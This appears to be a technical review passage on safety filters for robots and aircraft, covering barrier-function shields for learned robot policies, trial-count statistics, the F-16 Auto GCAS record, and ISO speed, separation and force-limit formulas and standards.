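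Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, tested a different kind of filter on a Stretch, a mobile robot. A large model interprets the instruction and images, then passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small neural network that chooses the action. The small network also receives 11 distance readings from a lidar. It has only two layers of 32 units, so software can search for regions of sensor readings in which it always chooses a safe action, whatever the large model sends. The guarantee for these regions is probabilistic. At run time, a shield checks the action only when the readings fall outside them.

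The Stretch collided in none of its 18 physical episodes with the shield on and in five of 18 (27.8%) with it off. It completed 61.1% of episodes either way. Keeping the certificate separate from the large model limits the harm when the model misreads the scene, because the model's errors can't invalidate the certificate. But the certificate covers only what the lidar measures. If the 11 readings are single beams spread evenly over the forward half-circle, neighbouring beams are about 31 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre, and a chair leg could stand between them undetected.

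### Demonstrations judged by the barrier value

Wilkinson and colleagues ran the Caltech filter at 150 Hz on a Franka FR3 arm with two lidars and two stereo cameras, but they did not report results over a counted set of trials. In a cluttered scene, the arm without the filter picked up a banana and completed its task but hit several objects on the way. With the filter, it completed the same task without a collision. In a longer run, the arm completed two pick-and-place tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. It yielded to them and resumed when the space cleared.

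The main measurement from these runs is the barrier function h, which stayed positive throughout the longer run. The software calculates h from its own obstacle map, so the positive values show that the filter kept the arm within the mapped safe set, but they aren't an independent measurement of contact.

A negative h does not always mean a collision. Bahati and colleagues reported that h was briefly negative in an earlier humanoid test, although the robot didn't collide with the moving obstacle. A contact sensor or a separate camera would give a better record of collisions, and h would still be useful for finding out why they happened.

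*Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (Bena, Bahati and colleagues, 2025) then extended the Caltech method to account for the robot's shape and plan ahead around moving obstacles. Many filters for mobile robots treat the robot as a circle. If a humanoid is 30 centimetres from front to back and carries a box 90 centimetres wide, the circle has to be at least 90 centimetres across, so the filter would reject a 60-centimetre gap that the robot could fit through sideways.

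Their filter therefore shrinks the free space by the robot's actual outline, separately for each direction it might face. It then solves Poisson's equation for each direction, which gives an h that depends on heading as well as position. The software also estimates how obstacles are moving and assumes they will keep the same velocity in the near future. An optimiser plans a sequence of movements towards the goal 100 times a second, letting h lose no more than a fixed share of its value at each step.

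The prediction matters because solving Poisson's equation took 20 to 100 milliseconds, and a ball moving at 3 metres a second travels up to 30 centimetres in that time. A Unitree G1 humanoid and a Go2 four-legged robot each dodged a ball by stepping aside and turning to present a narrower profile. The G1 also carried a long load through a narrow corridor during a 100-second run, while a person set its goals by remote control without regard to obstacles.

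Bena and colleagues published representative runs without counts. They write that h stayed positive for "the preponderance" of the corridor run, which is a weaker claim than saying it stayed positive throughout. They acknowledge that safety can't be formally guaranteed when the future motion of obstacles is unknown. An overhead camera and a motion-capture system tracked the scene, and a desktop computer did the calculations, so the trials didn't test whether a robot could do both with its own equipment.

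No language model drove these robots. The learned component was the G1's walking controller, which carries out the velocities that the filter commands. The filter relies on this controller to follow those velocities closely and doesn't check whether the next step will keep the robot balanced.

### How many runs are enough

When a robot has no collisions in n independent runs, the largest collision rate p still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

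(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The left-hand side is the probability of n clean runs. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Applied to the filtered runs above, the exact formula gives:

| Trial | Filtered runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | 18 | 15% |
| Römer and colleagues | 120 | 2.5% |
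| Huang and colleagues | 960 | 0.3% |

The last row includes 720 runs in which Huang and colleagues changed the size, type or position of the obstacle. Römer and colleagues define a failure as a violation of the safety rule.

To show that a robot collides in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, a laboratory needs about 3,000 runs without a collision, or about 4,700 runs if one collision occurs. This is feasible for a short task. Sorting runs with PACS took about 33 seconds each, so 3,000 would take 27 hours plus the time to reset the blocks. But one in 1,000 is still a high rate for a robot in daily use, since a robot doing 200 tasks a day would collide every five days on average. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million runs without a collision, or three years of continuous sorting.

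Comparisons between similar filters also need large samples. In Agarwal's simulations, guarding the wrist and forearm reduced collisions with stationary hazards from 31% to 25%. A researcher would need about 850 independent runs with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference on a physical arm. A few dozen physical runs can reveal only large effects, so simulation is the practical way to compare such designs.

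More runs don't help if they all resemble each other. Arms with AEGIS-type filters had no collisions in Huang and colleagues' 960 runs but collided in 27% to 31% of SafeLIBERO episodes. The physical scenes usually had a single obstacle on the direct path, which is easier to identify than one among many objects, and the arm's unguarded elbow may have had little to hit. The 0.3% limit applies only to scenes of that kind and, strictly, only to the tested versions of the policy and filter, so the count of runs restarts after a software update.

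Physical trials test the timing of the whole system, which many simulations can't do. A simulator can pause while the software calculates, but the person carrying the bottle in Agarwal's trial kept walking while a laptop ran the policy, the tracker and the filter together. Real depth cameras also produce stray points and blind spots that simulated ones may lack. But the trials took place in laboratories, on short tasks with hazards that the researchers had chosen. They don't show how often a filter fails after months of wear, when a camera has shifted on its mount, or among people who have stopped paying attention to the robot.

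## The service record in aircraft and factories, and what robot standards require

The best-documented safety filter in regular service is the *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Auto GCAS) in the F-16 fighter. It takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. It is meant for cases where the aircraft is working properly but the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. The US Air Force calls such crashes *controlled flight into terrain*. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), they cause 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

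### A recovery at the last moment

Auto GCAS is a switching filter with a single backup controller, an autopilot that rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g). Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of slides from the 2009 flight tests, describes how the system decides when to use it:

1. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. The prediction covers a short delay, the roll, the pull and the climb that follows, and it depends on the aircraft's weight, load and available thrust.
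2. It reads ground heights around that path from a stored terrain map.
3. It sorts these heights by distance and keeps the highest in each band, which reduces the terrain to a two-dimensional profile.
4. It compares the predicted path with the profile, allowing for errors in both.

*Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the autopilot takes over the instant the path touches the profile. The pilot can cancel the recovery at any time. The third step is cautious because it treats a hill at the side of the scanned area as if it were straight ahead.

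Skoog's team used seconds rather than metres to measure how late the system acts. *Available reaction time* is how much longer the system could have delayed the recovery with the aircraft still clearing the ground. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 550 knots loses about 200 metres of height every second, or 300 metres in 1.5 seconds. In a 5-degree descent at the same speed, it loses only 37 metres in that time. A fixed height margin would therefore be too small for the dive or needlessly large for the shallow descent.

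The test crews simulated every run first. They began with at least four seconds of available reaction time, then repeated selected dives with three, two and finally 1.5 seconds. The tests covered dives of up to 90 degrees, inverted flight, and different loads and terrain.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

Skoog lists three design criteria in order of priority. The system must do no harm, must not impede the pilot, and must prevent collisions. Collision prevention comes last because a system that fails either of the first two may not stay switched on.

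Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of earlier warning systems, because pilots learned to ignore them. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version, says that pilots will turn off an automatic system that constantly interferes, and that needless recoveries could distract or disorient them.

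Pilots can tolerate Auto GCAS because it acts late. Fighter pilots regularly fly low and dive at targets, so a system that intervened whenever the ground was close would disrupt ordinary missions. Auto GCAS is designed to intervene only after a pilot who was conscious and aware of the danger would have reacted, according to Aviation Today (2018).

A barrier filter with a low gain begins correcting early. In *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) combine a barrier function with a second control method that adapts the barrier's behaviour to the flight conditions. They aim to keep the barrier from intervening when it isn't needed.

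Slower aircraft need more than one recovery manoeuvre. A light aircraft can't climb steeply enough to rely on a pull-up alone, so the FAA VAIL Project's design also considers climbing turns to the left and right. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, evaluated how well a NASA system tuned for a light aircraft protected against ground collisions and how much of a nuisance it was.

Under its "do no harm" rule, Auto GCAS switches itself off if it can't verify the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and roll), and a trained pilot still has the controls. The rule doesn't transfer directly to a robot. If the filter on an arm switches itself off, the VLA model's commands reach the motors unchecked, so a robot's filter should hand over to a backup controller instead.

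### Counting the saves

The most recent official count comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system. Its undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* claims 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch repeated the company's figures when she announced that Israeli F-16s would get the system, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

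A "save" is a judgement about what would have happened without the system. In some cases that judgement is easy. Lockheed Martin, for example, describes a student pilot who blacked out in a hard manoeuvre and regained consciousness while Auto GCAS was already rolling the aircraft upright. The judgement is less certain when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a second later.

Accident rates provide a check that doesn't depend on this judgement. Fabara reports 34 F-16 accidents of this kind between 1992 and 2004, or 2.6 a year. The FAA VAIL Project reports none in more than eight years among F-16s with Auto GCAS. The older figure covers the entire fleet, and not every F-16 later received the system. But even if the equipped aircraft had accounted for only a quarter of the earlier accidents, the old rate would predict about five in eight years, and the probability of having none by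 chance would be less than 1%.

Training, missions and flying hours may also have changed, so the difference may not be due to the system alone. But the fall is large and consistent with the number of saves. In 2012 the Air Force projected that Auto GCAS would save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet. The current counts are already close to 14 aircraft and above 10 people.

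The system also had far more testing than any filter for a VLA model. The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, the true failure rate would be below 0.18%, at 95% confidence. If recoveries on the same flight tended to succeed or fail together, the limit would be 2.9%. But the test pilots chose when and where to dive, so neither figure directly gives the failure rate in service.

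### Two crashes outside its protection

An F-16C crashed in a Michigan forest at night in December 2020, killing its pilot, who had become disoriented in cloud. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) notes that the aircraft didn't have Auto GCAS. It had an older function that warns the pilot when the aircraft's height above the ground falls to the height needed for a 4 g pull-up, plus a buffer.

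The ground-proximity warning never came because it relied on a radar altimeter under the fuselage, which can't measure the distance to the ground when the aircraft is banked or pitched too far. The investigators' reconstruction put the aircraft outside the altimeter's working range from the start of the upset until impact. The sensor was adequate for normal flight but failed in the attitudes that precede this kind of crash. A robot's camera can have the same weakness if the arm blocks its view just as the gripper gets close to an obstacle.

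The reconstruction also shows how much the height needed to recover depends on the manoeuvre. At one point the aircraft was at 7,500 feet in a 45-degree dive at 550 knots. An immediate 7 g pull with the wings level and the engine at idle would have used about 2,000 feet. The pilot pulled about 4 g at most, which would have used 3,500 to 4,000 feet even under those conditions, and the dive then steepened.

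Auto GCAS might not have saved the pilot. His aircraft had lost its GPS signal, and he was realigning its navigation system in flight. Wetsig, in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, says that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database. Without a reliable position and attitude, the system might have switched itself off.

In May 2023 an F-16 with Auto GCAS crashed in South Korea after a partial loss of electrical power. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), the fault disabled the main navigation system and Auto GCAS within 30 seconds of each other. The pilot, flying in cloud with two horizon displays that disagreed, ejected at 710 feet.

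Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The same fault disoriented the pilot and disabled the system meant to protect a disoriented pilot. Experimental robots are often vulnerable to such failures. In Agarwal's physical trial, one laptop ran the policy, the tracker and the filter, so a laptop crash could have stopped all three.

### Keeping a robot away from people

Factory robots have a different kind of filter. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors measure how far away a person is, and the robot slows or stops so that it is at rest before the person can reach it. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 defines the smallest permitted distance, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives as

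S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped, S_r how far the robot moves before it reacts, and S_s how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second and the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the robot another 0.3 seconds to stop. With even braking, as in the simplified version in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, the first three terms are:

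- S_h = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres
- S_r = 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres
- S_s = 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 metres

The total is 0.89 metres before the allowances. More than two thirds of it comes from the person's movement, so slowing the robot helps mainly by shortening the time it needs to stop.

C depends on the sensor. For a light curtain, a row of beams that detects objects passing through it, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites the rule in another standard, ISO 13855. C is eight times the amount by which the smallest detectable object exceeds 14 millimetres. A curtain that detects objects as small as 30 millimetres adds 128 millimetres, which brings the distance in the example to 1.02 metres.

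The same condition can set a speed limit instead of a distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) solves it for the highest permitted speed. If S is the measured distance, v_h the person's speed, T_r the reaction time and a_s the robot's deceleration, and C now covers all the allowances, the limit is

v_max = √(v_h² + (a_s·T_r)² + 2·a_s·(S − C)) − a_s·T_r − v_h

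With the numbers above, a_s is 3.33 metres per second squared, and the limit falls as the person approaches:

| Distance left after allowances | Highest robot speed towards the person |
|---|---|
| 1.50 m | 1.63 m/s |
| 0.89 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.52 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.16 m | 0 |

A barrier filter limits speed by clearance in much the same way, but here the brakes and the assumed walking speed determine the curve, so there is no gain to choose. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) connects the two explicitly, using a barrier function based on the smallest distance between person and robot that the software predicts while the robot brakes to a stop. The method assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant during braking and relies on C to cover the error.

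Many factory cells use something simpler. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the inner field and runs at full speed when both are clear. When someone is only in the outer field, the robot's speed rises in proportion to their distance from the inner field. If the fields ended at 1 and 2 metres, the robot would run at half speed with a person 1.5 metres away.

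### What the formula depends on

A lower assumed human speed gives a shorter protective distance. ISO 13855 sets this speed at 1.6 metres a second for walking and 2 metres a second for reaching with a hand or arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) instead assumed 0.8 metres a second in a laboratory test with a UR5 arm, because the workspace was small. With the paper's other values, and if the robot brakes at a constant rate, the protective distance is about 35 centimetres. It would be 53 centimetres at 1.6 metres a second and 63 centimetres at 2 metres a second.

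The rule also slows production. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that combines learned components with conventional automation. The system surrounds each link of the robot with a sphere that grows as the robot speeds up, and it stops the robot if a person enters a sphere. This raised total production time by 11% compared with a robot that never stopped for people. A conventional method, which slows the robot according to its distance from a person, raised it more. The software recalculates the spheres every 0.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 16 centimetres in that time, so the reaction time in the formula has to include that interval.

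This factory rule can also protect people from a learned policy, because the monitor's calculation uses the robot's speed, its braking distance and the person's position, and does not depend on which software generates the motion. An integrator could put the same scanner around an arm that a VLA model controls without changing the calculation. The scanner would protect people in the room, but it would not protect objects such as a glass on the table.

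### Contact within limits

Some tasks require a person and a robot to touch, or to work closer together than the separation rule allows. *Power and force limiting* permits contact within the limits on force and pressure that the standard sets for each region of the body. The integrator converts these limits into a speed limit for the robot.

The conversion treats the collision as a moving mass that compresses a spring. If F_max is the largest permitted force and k the stiffness of the body region, the spring can store an energy of F_max²/(2k) before the force exceeds the limit. The energy of the collision is ½·μ·v², where v is the relative speed and

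μ = 1 / (1/m_r + 1/m_h)

combines the effective masses of the robot, m_r, and the body region, m_h. Setting the two energies equal gives

v_max = F_max / √(μ·k)

Suppose a hand has a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. If the robot's effective mass is 4 kilograms, the reduced mass μ is 0.52 kilograms and the speed limit is 0.71 metres a second. A hand trapped against a table can't move away, so μ rises to the robot's full 4 kilograms and the speed limit falls to 0.26 metres a second.

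*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that factories often run a robot at one constant speed, set for the worst possible contact in the cell. This is simple to verify but slow. The paper's framework uses neural networks to locate people's body parts, so the robot can move faster when nobody is within reach.

Force limiting is harder to apply to a robot that chooses what to pick up. In a factory, the integrator knows the gripper and the workpiece and can measure the forces of the worst likely contact. A household robot driven by a language model might pick up a sponge, a frying pan or a knife. The pan increases the robot's effective mass. The knife concentrates force on a thin edge, so the robot could cut someone without exceeding the force limit. A filter would need to lower the robot's speed limit according to the object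 in the gripper and block some movements near people.

### Hardware separate from the task computer

A proof about a filter assumes that the computer running it works. Factory safety standards address this assumption by having safety sensors send their signals to a dedicated safety controller, which can stop the robot even if the computer that plans the task freezes or sends a dangerous command.

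Engineers rate such a chain by its *performance level* (PL), from PL a, the lowest, to PL e. In the standard ISO 13849, PL e means an average of less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,100 years of continuous use. Engineers can't confirm so low a rate by running the robot and counting failures, because even much higher rates take so many trials to confirm. They calculate it from the failure rates of the parts, and they reduce it by duplicating the critical channels and adding circuits that detect faults.

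These calculations mostly concern hardware faults, but a neural network can fail to detect a crouching person even when its hardware works correctly. Suppose a camera system checks for people ten times a second and makes one dangerous mistake in a million checks, which would be an excellent result for image recognition. At 36,000 checks an hour, it would make a dangerous mistake about every 28 hours. That rate is 360,000 times the PL e limit. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because mistakes tend to come in runs and one missed image rarely leads to an injury. Even if the rate were a thousand times lower, it would be about 360 times the limit.

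Current laser scanners avoid much of this problem because they stop the robot for any object in the protective field, whether it is a person or a box, without having to recognise it. A learned detector is easiest to justify alongside such a scanner if it can only make the robot more cautious. If the detector lets the robot speed up when it finds nobody nearby, it performs a safety function, and missing a person becomes dangerous.

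Walking robots have a different gap in their safety chain. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a cell with safety-rated sensors and a safety controller around a humanoid. The cell's developers believe established methods could certify those parts to PL e, but they don't claim this for the whole system because the robot's own response is uncertified. A humanoid needs its balancing software to stop, unlike a robot arm, whose brakes can hold it still without power.

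The protective distance must allow for the humanoid's stopping time, which depends on the balancing policy and on where the robot is in its stride, so the developers can only use the longest time they have measured. It must also allow for the robot walking towards the light curtain while a person approaches from the other side. If the robot needed one second to reach a stable stance and walked at 0.8 metres a second, the safe bound would be (1.6 + 0.8) × 1 = 2.4 metres plus C, compared with the arm's 0.89 metres plus allowances. The developers limit the robot's speed and waypoints to keep the distance manageable, and present the result as a bound, not a certified separation.

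### What carries over

Auto GCAS and factory monitoring both succeed largely because they have few things to account for. Auto GCAS protects against one hazard, the ground, which doesn't move and was mapped in advance. It uses one recovery manoeuvre and a detailed model of how the aircraft performs it. The factory monitor applies one rule, to stop the machine before a person reaches it, on a floor plan that seldom changes.

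A robot arm's motion is at least as predictable as an aircraft's, so a designer can measure the arm's stopping time at each speed and load and use the results in a filter that checks whether the arm could still stop in time. The simpler barrier filters for VLA models do not account for stopping distance, although measuring it is routine in factories.

A household robot can't rely on a map of hazards as the F-16 does, because a kitchen has many fragile objects whose positions change daily. Its filter depends instead on software that finds those objects in camera images. The F-16's record supports the principle of a late, decisive override by a trusted controller, but it doesn't show how often such software is right.

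Robotics researchers would do well to copy aviation's attention to nuisance warnings. They usually report collisions and unfinished tasks, which together show that a filter got in the way but not how often it did so unnecessarily. In simulation, they could measure this directly by saving the state whenever the filter intervenes, then rerunning the episode from there without it. If no collision follows, the intervention was a nuisance. If a household robot keeps stopping for no visible reason, its owner may disable the filter, as pilots did with their warnings.

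### Which robots the standards cover

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 covers the complete installation. The current edition of part 1 appeared on 5 February 2025, according to Genorma's *ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025). The Robot Report says that the revision incorporates ISO/TS 15066, clarifies the requirements for functional safety (the reliability of safety controls) and adds cybersecurity where it affects safety.

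The move made the separation formula a requirement for conformity. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the formula is in Annex L, which is normative, so installations that rely on speed and separation monitoring must follow it to conform. The method for measuring contact forces is in Annex N, which is informative and only offers guidance.

The 2025 edition also divides robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, Class 1 contains very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their controls usually need only PL b. Nearly all other industrial robots fall into Class 2 and must meet higher requirements. A small desktop arm like the one in Agarwal's trial might qualify for Class 1, depending on its measured forces and what it holds.

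National standards bodies in Europe have until March 2027 to withdraw standards that conflict with ISO 10218-2, according to its Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025).

Neither part of ISO 10218 covers the setting in which most VLA models are tested. Part 1 excludes service robots and consumer products used where the public has access, and part 2 also excludes uses where the public or non-working adults have access (ISO, 2025). The standard therefore covers a VLA-driven arm that packs boxes in a warehouse, but not the same arm clearing a family's table. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance.

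The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, allows a learned component to perform a safety function, under conditions. Its Annex I lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" among the products that an independent body must assess. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights stay fixed after training, as they do in most detectors and policies used on robots today. A manufacturer can avoid the question by giving the safety function to a conventional scanner and controller and using the network only for the task.
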